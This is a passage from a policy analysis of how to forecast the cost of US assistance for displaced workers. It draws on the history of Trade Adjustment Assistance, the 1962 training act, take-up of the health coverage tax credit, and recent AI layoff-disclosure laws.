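The U.S. Senate's bipartisan *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* would apply where AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff. The employer's layoff notice would have to name the type of AI and estimate the percentage of job losses due to it. A good-faith statement would be enough to comply, and the Department of Labor would write guidance on making these judgments. At a Senate hearing on the bill in July 2026, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center urged Congress to set standard definitions (Office of Senator Banks, 2026).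 The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, introduced in November 2025, goes beyond layoff notices and would require employers to report every quarter on layoffs, hires, retraining and unfilled positions "substantially" due to AI, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs?*.

Congress also chose the word "substantial" in 1981 to make TAA's test stricter. An adjustment program that used the same word as these bills could start with a narrower test than the one TAA used, at least on paper.

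California legislators changed the wording of Senate Bill 951 repeatedly within a single session. An early version covered job losses "caused in whole or primarily" by AI or other automation, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. By June 2026 legislators had narrowed that to "caused in whole" (Thomson Reuters, 2026), which would have exempted any layoff with a second cause. The version that became law on September 30 says "in whole or in substantial part" (CalMatters, *SB 951*, 2026). Employers will have to list the number of jobs, the occupations and the functions that the technology will take over. The law applies to layoffs of 50 or more people at sites with at least 75 employees, and to closures and relocations. Legislators removed a separate duty to report when a company permanently stops hiring for a job because of AI, and asked for a study instead. People whom a company never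 hires won't appear in layoff notices, and a program modeled on TAA would not cover them.

New York has the longest record, having included a checkbox on its layoff form since March 2025 for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. The National Law Review reported that over 160 companies filed notices in a little more than a year, and none attributed the layoffs to AI or automation. Michael Goldfarb, an employment attorney quoted in Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026), blames the lack of clear guidance on what counts and whether companies must answer. Connecticut's disclosure rule took effect in October 2026, and California's will start in July 2027.

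Employers cite AI much more often in job-cut announcements than on New York's form. Giella reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks these announcements, counted 142,393 cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, 21 percent of the total, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. Geography and timing explain part of the gap, but employers also have more reason to cite AI in an announcement, where it can impress investors, than on a state form, where it mostly invites questions.

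Neither source would be a safe basis for a cost estimate. A forecaster who relied on New York's notices would estimate that a program for workers displaced by AI costs nothing, and one who relied on the Challenger count would make about a fifth of announced cuts eligible. Both records also come from a period when no benefit depended on the reason an employer gave for a layoff. Once a federal benefit does, employers have a reason to attribute layoffs to AI, because the benefit makes a layoff easier on the staff at no cost to the company. Aho and Bayard described this incentive in TAA. Companies that lay off more workers pay higher unemployment insurance taxes, but TAA had no such charge, so it subsidized the firms whose workers qualified.

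### Keeping or dropping the cause test

The main budgetary argument for a cause test is that it limits spending. If AI accounted for 21 percent of layoffs, an uncapped program open to all displaced workers would have nearly five times as many eligible people as one restricted to workers displaced by AI, and it would cost nearly five times as much at the same benefits and take-up. A second argument is that the test directs money to the people a policy has harmed. This argument was strongest in 1962, when the government itself had cut the tariffs. It was weaker after 1974, when workers qualified whether or not a government decision had caused the imports, and it would be weaker still for jobs lost to a technology that private companies adopt.

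Aho and Bayard thought the best case for a separate trade program was political. Workers hurt by imports could block trade agreements that would benefit the whole country, and compensation reduced their opposition. Aho and Bayard found little evidence that these workers were worse off than other unemployed workers. A 1979 survey by Mathematica Policy Research found that TAA recipients had much the same occupations and backgrounds as people on ordinary unemployment insurance, and the few available studies did not show larger earnings losses. Workers displaced by machines may need the same help as workers displaced by imports. The Randall Commission, which reviewed US trade policy in 1953, had already rejected an early version of TAA as too narrow, and a group of economists who reviewed its report also preferred help for displaced workers in general.

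Cause tests also take time. In the late 1970s the first payment typically arrived 14 to 16 months after the layoff, and by then between half and 71 percent of recipients were back at work. Workers and unions took about seven months to file a petition, and the Department of Labor often took five or six more to decide, although the law allowed it 60 days. Payments that late could do little to support people while they were unemployed, and training was of little use to those who had already found jobs. The PREPARE Act would commission a study of these problems for a possible "Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program", including whether officials should grant preliminary approval before they finish investigating. Preliminary approval would shorten the wait, but some people would be paid who later turn out not to qualify, and a forecaster would need to estimate how many.

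Dropping the cause test removes from the forecast the factor that varied most in TAA's early history. Costs still depend on layoffs, take-up and benefits, but no longer on how officials interpret "substantial". The European Union eventually dropped the cause test from its own fund, the EGF. A program without the test is likely to be larger and easier to predict, and legislators who want to spend less can cap it instead.

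The United States had both kinds of program in the 1980s. Title III of the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 served displaced workers regardless of why they lost their jobs, on a fixed appropriation. That appropriation was $223 million for fiscal 1987, compared with an expected $206 million for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). Title III had enrolled about 146,000 people in the most recent year with data, slightly more than the number of workers expected to be certified for TAA. The Reagan administration proposed to abolish TAA and replace Title III with a single program for all displaced workers. It requested about twice the two programs' combined funding, but the new program would have left out some of the benefits that TAA paid.

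## Forecasting how many jobs will be lost and when

Whether or not a program has a cause test, its cost depends on how many people lose their jobs each year. Most layoffs are ordinary ones that happen every year as firms close, lose customers or cut shifts, and firms later recall many of the workers. A new technology or a surge of imports adds a shock to these layoffs. The shock has a total size (the number of jobs it eventually eliminates) and a timing (how many it eliminates each year).

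Suppose a technology eliminates one million jobs and employers lay off everyone who held them. CBO expects 6.0 million people to start regular unemployment benefits in 2026. If the layoffs were spread evenly over ten years, they would add less than 2 percent a year to that number, and forecasters might not notice them. If they all happened in one year, they would add 17 percent. The ten-year cost would be similar, though people would probably stay unemployed longer if they were all laid off in the same year. But a forecaster who had assumed an even spread would underestimate the added cost by 90 percent in the year of the layoffs and predict costs that did not occur in the other nine.

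Employers can also cut jobs without laying anyone off. *MDTA*, a Department of Labor history by Gladys Roth Kremen, quotes Walter Buckingham of the Georgia Institute of Technology telling Congress that the worker displaced by automation "is the one who is not hired". A program that pays people after a layoff would spend nothing on such losses, so a cost estimate based on even a perfect forecast of jobs eliminated would be too high.

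Two American forecasts failed in opposite directions. In 1962 Congress prepared for automation to displace many skilled workers, but most of the people who sought help were not in that group. In 1980 a surge of laid-off auto workers sought help from a program whose forecasters had not allowed for one.

### The automation scare and the 1962 training act

Unemployment rose from 3.9 percent in 1947 to 5.7 percent in 1960, and it did not fall back to its earlier level after the recessions of the 1950s. Many Americans blamed automation. Union leaders pointed to particular industries. George Meany of the AFL-CIO noted that steel output had dropped 3 percent from its 1959 level while steel employment had fallen 12 percent. Railroad employment was down 10 percent, although railroads carried as much freight as in 1957.

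Economists disagreed about what these losses meant for the whole country. "Structural" economists thought the unemployed lacked the skills for the new jobs, so more government spending or lower taxes would raise prices and leave them out of work. They expected the number of people who needed retraining to grow with every new machine. "Aggregate" economists thought total demand was too low and that most of the unemployed would find work once it rose, so they expected the number who needed retraining to shrink as soon as the economy picked up.

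The Manpower Development and Training Act, which President Kennedy signed on March 15, 1962, followed the structural view. Wolfbein (1962), who ran the Labor Department's automation office, reports in *The Manpower Development And Training Act Of 1962* that it authorized $435 million for training from July 1962 to June 1965. Unemployed heads of households with at least three years of work experience could receive an allowance for up to 52 weeks, about equal to their state's unemployment benefits. The law (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 87-415*, 1962) required the Secretary of Labor to promote ways of preventing and easing the "undesirable manpower effects from automation".

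Supporters spoke of large numbers without giving a forecast. Kennedy (1962), in *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Manpower Development and Training Act*, promised training for "hundreds of thousands of workers". Kremen's account, which follows the hearings, bills and reports from 1955 onwards, contains no official estimate of how many workers automation would displace. The budget was not based on one either. The $435 million came to about $80 for each of the 5.4 million people unemployed in February 1961. It would have come to $1,450 each for 300,000 trainees.

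Without a projected number of displaced workers, nobody can calculate a percentage error for 1962, but the planners' assumption about who would need help can be checked. An early version of the bill would have admitted only unemployed heads of families over 30 with at least five years of work behind them, which roughly describes experienced workers who had lost their jobs to machines. The final act was less strict. Eli Ginzberg, a Columbia University economist who chaired the act's national advisory committee, recalls in *MDTA and CETA* (1996) that the Labor Department still concentrated its first courses on people with at least three years in the labor market, because its staff thought that rising unemployment came largely from automation.

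Less than a year after the program began, the department's researchers noticed that many applicants had very little education, training or skill, and the program then shifted towards serving them. Congress expanded the training for young people in the mid-1960s, and officials later added places for people in poverty, older workers, prisoners and returning Vietnam veterans. By the act's tenth year, skilled workers who had lost jobs to automation were one of eight groups on Ginzberg's list of those it aimed to serve. The average enrollee trained for 22 weeks, which Ginzberg considered much too short to make them competitive even for an entry-level job.

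The economy was probably part of the reason for the change. Unemployment fell below 4 percent in 1966, and employers competing for staff had more reason to hire experienced workers without government help. But the boom can't fully explain the change, because the researchers had noticed the applicants' low schooling in the program's first year, when unemployment was still above 5 percent. Some politicians had also wanted from the start for the act to reach disadvantaged people. In September 1962 Kennedy listed poorly educated, unskilled youth among the three groups who could benefit most. Vice President Johnson told Ginzberg's committee that he had won over conservative southern senators by arguing that the act would help poor Black southerners support themselves, and that he had promised the administration would not publicize this goal.

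The forecast of displaced skilled workers therefore predicted the demand for training poorly, partly because it was wrong and partly because the program never served only those workers. Since Congress had fixed the budget in advance, the error changed who received the money rather than causing an overrun. *The Many Lives of Federal Job Training* (Mullin, 2022) describes federal programs alternating in a similar way over the following decades between emphasizing displaced workers and emphasizing disadvantaged people.

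### What the data of 1962 could show

Concern about automation continued for several years after the act passed. Commentary's *Automation and the State* argued that national output had grown by as much as 6 percent a year without creating jobs for "the displaced, the young, the unskilled". It predicted that industries such as cars, steel and clothing would never increase sales enough to replace the jobs they had lost. The chairman of a U.S. Senate hearing on a bill to create a national commission on automation said the committee had already heard some 26 witnesses on the subject.

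Congress did create the commission, which concluded in 1966 that high unemployment had come mainly from demand that grew too slowly to keep up with rising productivity and a growing labor force. In its view, technology did much to determine which workers lost their jobs and where, while total demand determined how many people were unemployed and for how long. The strongest evidence for this view was that unemployment had fallen a long way by 1966. The pessimists may have been right that the old industries would not rehire the people they had let go, but employment grew elsewhere.

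Some evidence that slow growth was causing high unemployment was available at the time. In another statement on unemployment, Kennedy reported that the economy had added about 900,000 nonfarm jobs a year from 1947 to 1957 and fewer than 500,000 a year since, and he attributed high unemployment largely to slower growth. Over five years, the shortfall is about two million jobs. But the figures also fit the structural explanation, because automation could have let firms expand without hiring. Economists could not tell which explanation was right until growth sped up, after the act.

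A forecaster in 1962 could have known that two reputable explanations led to opposite forecasts, but not which one to use. The evidence from steel and railroads did not help, because it measured losses in industries chosen because their losses were large. Congress limited the cost of a mistake by authorizing the program for three years, a compromise between the administration's four and the two a House subcommittee wanted.

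### The auto layoffs of 1980

The number of workers certified for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in fiscal 1980 was far higher than the recent record suggested. In 1979 and 1980 a rise in oil prices and a recession reduced demand for large American cars, as Guth and Lee describe, while imports of small Japanese cars increased. The Department of Labor certified groups covering an estimated 125,201 workers in fiscal 1979, 688,923 in 1980 and 50,126 in 1981, according to the Division of Trade Adjustment Assistance's *Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Estimated Number of Workers Covered by Certifications*.

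These are not exact counts. Officials estimated the size of each group when they certified it, and a certification covered layoffs over about three years, so an employer could later lay off more people, recall some or cancel planned layoffs. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* gives slightly different figures:

| Fiscal year | Workers certified | Workers receiving income support | Income support, $ millions |
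|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 165,866 | 155,005 | 257 |
| 1979 | 140,079 | 132,188 | 256 |
| 1980 | 684,766 | 531,895 | 1,622 |
| 1981 | 51,072 | 281,426 | 1,440 |
| 1982 | 19,465 | 30,463 | 103 |
| 1983 | 56,173 | 30,032 | 37 |

The number of certified groups fell from 1,029 in 1979 to 993 in 1980, but the average group grew from about 122 workers to 694. A forecaster who tracked only the number of successful petitions would have missed the surge in certified workers.

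About 592,000 of the workers certified in 1980, or 86 percent, came from the auto industry. All other industries together accounted for roughly 93,000, well below the total certified the year before. The shock was large for TAA but concentrated in one industry, so a forecast based on national averages would have understated it even with the right unemployment rate.

Most of the increase came from applications, which covered 3.9 times as many workers as in 1979. The share approved also rose, from 65 to 81 percent, because the department approved more than 90 percent of the auto workers who applied. A forecaster who knew the exact number of applicants but used the usual approval rate would have underestimated the number of certified workers by about 20 percent.

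Many of these layoffs were probably temporary. In surveys from 1979 and 1980, two thirds of the people who received TAA payments eventually returned to their old jobs. These surveys mostly describe workers who lost their jobs before the surge, and recalls in the auto industry may have been less common afterwards. Still, they show that TAA paid many workers during ordinary temporary layoffs, which a forecast of permanent job losses to imports would have left out. Both kinds of layoff increase in a recession, and an official who certifies a plant does not know which workers will return.

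### The estimates made in 1979

CBO first estimated that the worker provisions of the 1979 House bill, which would have covered suppliers' workers, would add $177.3 million to TAA's cost in fiscal 1980. On October 26, after the fiscal year had begun, CBO lowered that estimate to $133.0 million and put the added cost of the whole bill, including aid to firms, at $145.2 million, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Improvements to the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (1979).

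Changes to the bill and its starting date had reduced the estimate for workers by a quarter in a year when the economic outlook was getting worse. The committee had narrowed a provision to pay some workers for old layoffs, which cut its cost from $50 million to $30 million, and CBO reduced most other items by about 25 percent because it assumed that the law would take effect in December. CBO wrote that its recent forecast showed significant increases in unemployment and that these could add to the bill's cost, "but we are unable to quantify the potential impact".

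For two of the smaller provisions, CBO raised the Labor Department's fiscal 1979 figures by the expected increase in consumer prices. This method assumed the same number of claimants in 1980 as in 1979, so it did not allow for a shock. The number of people on TAA income support turned out to be four times as high in 1980.

The $145.2 million is not comparable to the $1.6 billion that the government paid out in 1980, because it measured what the bill would add, and suppliers' workers did not gain coverage until 2002. CBO used $100 million as the full-year cost of covering these workers, equal to 39 percent of what TAA spent on income support in fiscal 1979. If the extension had been in force in 1980 and kept that proportion, it would have cost about $630 million. This figure is rough, but an auto recession would also have put many parts workers out of work, so an estimate based on a normal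 year was very likely several times too low.

Forecasters had some warning of this. By the summer of 1979 CBO had noted the unsettled oil market, and by October it expected higher unemployment. In July the Senate Finance Committee staff had published a table of TAA's payments by the union that had petitioned for the workers. Groups represented by the United Auto Workers accounted for 59 of the 1,874 certified petitions on which payments had started, or 3 percent, but received $161.6 million of the $658 million paid, or 25 percent. The average auto petition had cost about $2.7 million, almost eight times the average for all petitions. Most of the workers certified before 1980 made shoes, clothes, textiles or leather, so a reader who looked only at the number of workers would not have seen how much the cost depended on cars.

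CBO could have used these data to estimate what a recession might cost without predicting when one would come. The average recipient got $1,649 in fiscal 1978, so each additional 100,000 recipients would have cost about $165 million at that rate. Legislators could then have decided for themselves how many recipients to expect. The estimate would still have been too low, because payments per person nearly doubled by 1980, but it would have given legislators a rough idea of the cost.

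The exact timing was harder to predict. TAA's cost in fiscal 1980 depended on when motorists stopped buying large cars, when the companies responded, when the unions petitioned and how quickly the Department of Labor ruled. Aho and Bayard suggested that shifts in trade are "possibly less predictable" than shifts in tastes or technology, but noted that nobody had really investigated the question. If they were right, displacement by technology would be easier to forecast, though perhaps not by much. In 1962, even after technology had eliminated many jobs in some industries, economists disagreed about how much unemployment it had caused.

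### The cuts of 1981 and the forecast that followed

The surge made TAA an obvious target for a new administration that wanted to reduce spending. Auditors had criticized the program before most of the money went out. In *Restricting Trade Act Benefits to Import-Affected Workers Who Cannot Find a Job* (1980), Congress's audit agency, the GAO, recommended paying only people who were still unemployed and could not find work.

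Congress adopted a similar approach in the budget law of 1981. The Senate Finance Committee's *Trade Act Amendments of 1981* (1981) proposed that workers use up their state unemployment benefits before receiving TAA payments, and that the payments be no higher than those benefits. The final law included both changes. It limited most people to 52 weeks of the two benefits combined, with 26 more for those in approved training, and ended the extra weeks for older workers. The new rules took effect on October 1, 1981, the first day of fiscal 1982.

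Before the cuts, the forecast for fiscal 1982 was about $1.5 billion, close to the level of the two previous years. The cuts were meant to reduce spending to $205 million. James Dorn of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, later estimated income support at $101.6 million in an article also called *Trade Adjustment Assistance*. The government spent $103 million on income support. Dorn's estimate was close largely because his article appeared after most or all of the year had passed. The $205 million target was about twice the spending on income support and about 70 percent above total spending of $121 million, which included training and other services.

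The $1.5 billion forecast is more useful because the expected savings depended on it. By that forecast, the government spent almost $1.4 billion less than it would have under the old rules. Dorn attributed the drop to the new benefit formula because Congress had repealed the stricter test of cause before it took effect.

The table above points to another explanation. In fiscal 1981, before the new rules began, the number of workers certified fell by 93 percent, but spending fell by only 11 percent. Payments lagged because workers applied late and officials took months to decide, so many people certified in 1980 collected their money in 1981. By the end of that year the backlog was shrinking and few newly certified workers were joining it, so spending was likely to fall steeply in 1982 whatever Congress did.

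From fiscal 1977 to 1980, the number of people receiving payments each year was between 42 and 64 percent of the workers certified in that year and the one before. If certifications in 1982 had stayed at their 1981 level, there would have been between 43,000 and 66,000 recipients at the same ratio. At the 1981 average of about $5,100 each, the old rules would have cost roughly $220 million to $340 million. By this estimate, the law saved between $120 million and $240 million, rather than $1.4 billion.

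The law probably saved more than this. Some certifications from 1980 were still valid in fiscal 1982, and workers could use them again if they lost their jobs a second time. GAO, quoted by Dorn, compared a certification to a bank account that workers could draw on for up to two years, whatever caused the later layoffs. Under the old rules, many auto workers might have drawn on theirs in the 1982 recession. The law also required workers to use up state benefits first, which excluded people who found work within about six months, so it reduced the number of recipients as well as the payment to each. The savings probably lie between the two figures, and the available data do not allow a more exact estimate.

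Certifications fell partly because officials became much stricter, and forecasters in 1981 who were projecting spending under existing law would not normally have assumed that the agency was about to reject most applicants. But they did not need to predict that decision in full, because the department issued certifications throughout the year and the count was already falling while spending remained high. A forecaster who started from recent certifications would have seen the decline several months earlier than one who started from the previous year's spending and carried the peak forward.

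Unemployment was no better a predictor of TAA spending in these years. The recession of 1982 and 1983 was deep, but income support under TAA fell to $37 million in fiscal 1983, about 2 percent of its level in 1980. A forecast based on 1980, when TAA spending rose with unemployment, would have predicted another surge.

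## Take-up: how many eligible workers claim

Many workers certified for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) never claim its benefits. In 2001 the Department of Labor certified 213,609 workers, and 33,800 of them received benefit checks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Standoff Over Workers’ Aid May Hinder Trade Measures*. That is a take-up rate of 16 percent, compared with about 92 percent among workers certified between 1975 and 1978. Even with an exact count of eligible workers, a forecast for 2001 that used the 1970s rate would have predicted nearly six times the actual number of recipients.

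The number of eligible workers is often harder to establish than the number who claim. From 1994 to 2002, a separate program covered workers hurt by trade with Canada and Mexico, and many groups of workers applied to both programs. GAO's 2000 review, *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, counted 832,499 workers certified under the two programs for fiscal 1995 to 1999. Basic income support went to 155,806 people, or 19 percent. But officials estimated that three quarters of the 260,000 workers in the smaller program were also counted in the larger one. Without those duplicates, take-up was about 24 percent.

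### Why certified workers did not claim

After the 1981 cuts, TAA paid income support only once state unemployment benefits had run out. The main reason workers did not claim was probably that many had found jobs by then.

CBO relied on this rule when it scored a bill to extend TAA to service workers. CBO's *H.R. 3881 Trade Adjustment Assistance Equity for Service Workers Act of 2004* (2004) reports that the department certified 195,444 workers in fiscal 2003 and that about 48,000 people, or 25 percent, received cash and training benefits. CBO assumed a lower rate for service workers. It expected 85,000 to be eligible in the first full year and 15,000 of them, or 18 percent, to collect benefits, because survey data showed that displaced service workers were less likely than factory workers to receive unemployment insurance and exhaust it. The bill would also have admitted about 7,000 more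 manufacturing workers a year, and CBO expected 1,900 of them, or 27 percent, to collect benefits. At that rate, CBO would have projected about 23,000 service workers collecting benefits instead of 15,000.

Low take-up for this reason doesn't mean the program failed to reach people, but other reasons are less benign. From 1988, workers had to be in approved training or have a waiver to receive income support. *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, the House Ways and Means Committee's guide to the program, describes the rules after 2002. Workers who wanted the additional weeks of support had to apply for training within 210 days of their certification or layoff, whichever came later. Waivers were available on six grounds, such as poor health or a likely recall, and normally lasted six months.

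Lack of awareness was probably a smaller obstacle for workers whose groups had been certified. State agencies had to write to each worker they believed a certification covered, publish a notice in local newspapers and tell people who applied for unemployment benefits about TAA. Lack of awareness was a bigger problem before certification, when someone had to file a petition. CBO noted that service workers were less likely to belong to a union and knew less about how to apply.

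Money was another obstacle. The average TAA check was $217 a week in 2000, or about $940 a month, while family health insurance could cost $500 a month or more. The Los Angeles Times reported that Pat McCoy, who had several chronic illnesses and had lost a stockroom job at a Maine lumber mill, paid $724 a month to keep health insurance while studying for a master's degree. McCoy cashed in a retirement account to cover the bills. Income support lasted only 18 months, so some people dropped out of two-year degree courses.

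Take-up was lowest for the benefits that workers had to pay for first. From 1995 to 1999, only 2,802 people used the job search allowance, then limited to $800, and 4,737 used the relocation allowance, each well under 1 percent of certified workers. Most state officials in GAO's survey instead attributed the low take-up to workers not wanting to leave their families and communities. If they were right, a larger allowance would have attracted few additional claimants.

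Take-up varies widely between places. When Levi Strauss closed its plants in Roswell, New Mexico, in early 1998, all 571 laid-off workers were eligible for TAA, and 374, or 65 percent, enrolled in training. Nationally, 18 percent of eligible workers enrolled in TAA training in fiscal 1999. A forecaster could use a national average for a program that serves hundreds of plants, but the average may be badly wrong if one industry or region dominates the layoffs, as the auto industry did in 1980.

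Take-up also changes from year to year. In 1995, 31 percent of eligible workers enrolled in TAA training. Between 1995 and 1999, the number of workers certified under the two trade programs combined rose by 92 percent, while the number in training rose by only 12 percent. A strong job market explains some of this gap, but GAO also found that some states had set up waiting lists or suspended training because federal money arrived late.

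Low training enrollment was therefore partly due to rationing. In 2004, CBO estimated that doubling the annual cap on training money from $220 million to $440 million would add about $1.2 billion to spending over ten years, and that roughly half of this would go to people who already qualified. A forecast that applies the take-up rate of a capped benefit to a new, uncapped one will be too low.

### A health insurance credit that cost a fifth of its forecast

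In the Trade Act of 2002, Congress tried to remove one of the obstacles, the cost of health insurance. The Health Coverage Tax Credit paid 65 percent of the premium for workers who qualified for TAA and for retirees aged 55 to 64 whose pensions had been taken over by the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, a federal insurer of private pension plans. Even people who owed no income tax could receive the credit. Recipients could claim it on their tax return or, from August 2003, have the government pay it each month to their insurer.

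The Joint Committee on Taxation's *General Explanation of Tax Legislation Enacted in the 107th Congress* (2003) forecast that the health coverage tax credit would cost $4.8 billion for fiscal 2003 to 2012. GAO's *Health Coverage Tax Credit* (2010) reports the outcome for the first six years.

| Year | Forecast, $ millions | Credits paid, $ millions | Paid as share of forecast | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
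| 2003 | 294 | 45 | 15% | 21,507 |
| 2004 | 399 | 81 | 20% | 27,115 |
| 2005 | 452 | 91 | 20% | 27,816 |
| 2006 | 470 | 99 | 21% | 27,469 |
| 2007 | 488 | 102 | 21% | 26,835 |
| 2008 | 506 | 96 | 19% | 24,824 |
| Total | 2,609 | 515 | 20% | |

The forecast covers fiscal years and the outcome covers calendar years, but the difference matters little. The credits come to 18 percent of the forecast for fiscal 2004 to 2009.

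Spending stayed at about a fifth of the forecast for five years, and the number of participants fell after 2005. In GAO's *Health Coverage Tax Credit* (2004), federal, state, health plan and union officials gave the program's newness as one reason for the early shortfall. If that had been the main cause, spending would have moved towards the forecast as the program matured.

The officials' other explanations fit the later years better. Claimants had to deal with several federal and state agencies and meet separate tax, labor and health insurance conditions. This took three to six months, during which they had to pay the entire premium, and the people most likely to need the credit were among the least able to afford that. The average premium for TAA recipients was $480 a month, so the wait could cost between $1,440 and $2,880. Once the monthly credit began, a single person's 35 percent share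 of the premium took about 13 percent of the average income support, and the share for two people took about 25 percent. At those rates, the full premium during the wait would have taken about 37 percent for one person and 71 percent for two.

Claimants also had a limited choice of insurance. They could use the credit to stay on their former employer's plan, but if the employer had closed its plan, they usually needed an option that their state had approved. In March 2004, according to CBO, 23 states had not approved any.

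Insurers had little reason to recruit claimants. The Internal Revenue Service, which ran the credit, told GAO that it paid more than 1,000 insurers and plan administrators on behalf of nearly 30,000 people, an average of fewer than 30 customers each.

Credits for displaced workers fell further short of the forecast than credits for retirees did. The Joint Committee had expected TAA recipients to account for 53 percent of the cost in fiscal 2004. In July of that year, about 60 percent of the people receiving the monthly credit were retirees, and retirees' premiums were higher. If all of that year's credits followed this pattern, displaced workers received roughly 12 percent of the amount forecast for them and retirees roughly 29 percent. Retirees had a stable pension and could remain eligible for years. Displaced workers' eligibility depended on their status in the TAA program, which the Internal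 Revenue Service had to confirm with state agencies every month.

### Measuring the take-up of the health credit

Published take-up rates for the Health Coverage Tax Credit differ by a factor of almost four. California Healthline's *Enrollment Low in Health Insurance Tax Credit Program for Displaced Workers* reported that less than 6 percent of more than 230,000 eligible people were enrolled in July 2004. Dorn, Varon and Pervez (2005) found in *Limited Take-Up of Health Coverage Tax Credits* that roughly 22 percent of eligible people received the credit in September 2004.

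The two rates, measured two months apart, differ almost fourfold because they are based on different groups. The lower rate is the number of people who had signed up for the monthly credit, divided by everyone whom state agencies and the pension insurer had identified as potentially eligible. Many of those people did not qualify, for example because they had Medicare, the public insurance for people over 65. The estimate by Dorn and colleagues covers all forms of the credit, and judging by their higher rate, they seem to have used a smaller eligible population. A forecaster can use either rate, as long as it is multiplied by the population it refers to. Applying the 22 percent rate to the longer list would produce a forecast almost four times too high.

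The higher rate also suggests that low take-up explains only part of the forecasting error. If 22 percent take-up produced $81 million in credits in 2004, full take-up would have cost about $370 million, which is less than the $399 million the Joint Committee had forecast. This figure is approximate because it applies one month's rate to the whole year. No estimator would expect everyone to claim, so the Joint Committee probably also overestimated the number of eligible people or the average credit. Its published table gives only dollar amounts, so the size of each error is unknown.

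The Joint Committee could have consulted the record of an earlier federal credit that helped low-income workers buy health insurance for their families. GAO's *Tax Policy* (1994) estimated that about a quarter of eligible people claimed that credit, which is close to the 22 percent of 2004. The populations differed, and GAO warned that it could not measure the eligible group accurately, but the earlier rate was a reason to expect that most eligible people would not claim a credit for health insurance.

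Low take-up did not reduce every cost in proportion. The Internal Revenue Service spent $161 million running the credit from 2003 to 2008, or 31 cents for every dollar of credit, partly because it had to build the computer systems no matter how few people used them.

### What happened when Congress made the credit easier to claim

The economic stimulus law of 2009 raised the credit from 65 to 80 percent of the premium, starting in April. From March, the law suspended a rule that generally required displaced workers to be receiving TAA payments and enrolled in training. From August, claimants could get credits for premiums they had paid while waiting for a decision. Congress also opened TAA to more kinds of workers that May.

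GAO compared the six months before April 2009 with the second half of the year. The number of people receiving the monthly credit rose by 36 percent, but the number of potentially eligible people also rose, by 23 percent, because of the recession and the wider rules. Dividing one by the other gives the change in take-up:

| Group | Take-up before | Take-up after |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers (TAA) | 6,043 of 109,028 (5.5%) | 10,076 of 152,244 (6.6%) |
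| Retirees with failed pension plans | 7,896 of 168,125 (4.7%) | 8,855 of 187,540 (4.7%) |
| Total | 13,939 of 277,153 (5.0%) | 18,931 of 339,784 (5.6%) |

Both groups got the larger credit, but only displaced workers gained from the suspension of the training rule. Take-up rose by about a fifth among displaced workers and did not change among retirees. This suggests that the eligibility rules deterred more people than the price did, but other factors may have contributed. Workers who lost their jobs in 2009 faced a much worse labor market than earlier ones, so they needed insurance more. Many retirees may already have had other coverage that they would not leave for a larger credit. GAO also lacked data on people who claimed the credit only on their tax returns, though they made up less than a fifth of participants in each year from 2006 to 2008.

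The Internal Revenue Service surveyed potentially eligible people in 2009. Those who were interested in the credit but did not plan to use it most often said they were ineligible. The next most common reason was that they could not afford the premiums, either while waiting for the credit or after it began. More than a fifth of the eligible people who did not plan to claim the credit had no insurance. Only 9 to 12 percent of people responded, so the results may not apply to those who did not.

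The changes brought in more people. GAO's *Private Health Insurance* (2012) counted 24,824 participants in 2008 and 43,864 in 2010. If the average credit had grown in line with the higher subsidy rate, the 2010 credits would have cost about $210 million. That is still less than 40 percent of the $541 million that the Joint Committee had forecast for 2010, when it assumed a narrower and less generous program.

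The credit first expired on January 1, 2014 (Fernandez, *Health Coverage Tax Credit*, 2015). The *TAA Modernization Act* (2026), a bill published in March 2026 by the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, would make it permanent. Estimators would now have more than a decade of claims to work from, but those claims would be a poor guide if Congress changed who pays first. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Congress used a different design to help people keep a former employer's health plan. According to a GAO review, the government covered the whole premium from April to September 2021, and employers recovered the cost through a tax credit. Under that design, the employer waited for reimbursement instead of the person who had lost a job.

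### Wage insurance

The 2002 law also created wage insurance for TAA-eligible workers aged 50 and over, as a five-year trial beginning in August 2003. Whoever filed a group's petition had to request wage insurance at the same time as ordinary TAA. Otherwise, the workers could qualify for retraining but not for wage insurance. The Department of Labor also had to find, among other things, that a significant number of workers at the firm were 50 or older and that their skills did not transfer easily to other jobs.

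To receive wage insurance, workers also had to take a lower-paid job before they exhausted their regular unemployment benefits, according to CBO, whereas TAA income support began only after those benefits ended. Older workers therefore had to choose early between a lower-paid job with a wage supplement and a longer period of unemployment with training. Those who learned of wage insurance a few months late might no longer be able to use it.

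The federal operating plan *Federal Unemployment Benefits and Allowances* allocated $10 million for wage insurance in fiscal 2004, $48 million in 2005, $52 million in 2006 and $23.5 million in 2007. The 2007 drop was 55 percent, while the allocation for TAA income support fell 13 percent that year, from $655 million to $572 million. These are allocations, not spending, so they don't show how forecasts compared with actual costs, but they suggest that officials had expected more claims than they received.

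Evidence from the later version of the benefit is similar. In fiscal 2016 and 2017, the government committed about half as much to wage insurance as the average pace implied by CBO's 2015 score. Neither comparison gives a take-up rate, because that would require the number of certified workers over 50 who had found a new job at lower pay, and those who never contacted the agency would be hard to count.

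In 2004, CBO expected little use of the benefit. It estimated that wage insurance, job search help and relocation aid for people made newly eligible by the service workers bill would together cost about $75 million over ten years, out of $5.9 billion for the expansion of TAA.

### Is low take-up normal?

About a quarter of eligible people claimed TAA income support in the late 1990s and the health credit of the early 1990s. Dorn and colleagues estimate a similar share for the health credit in 2004. That share does not hold for every benefit for workers in trouble, because TAA's take-up was about 92 percent in the 1970s, when it served the same kind of workers and its weekly payments were smaller in cash terms.

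Changes in the rules explain most of the difference in take-up between the 1970s and the late 1990s. In the 1970s workers could claim without first exhausting their unemployment benefits or entering training. The program also paid for past weeks of unemployment, so workers who had already returned to a job could apply and receive a lump sum, as many did. A new program with the 1970s rules could have almost four times as many recipients as the late-1990s rate implies.

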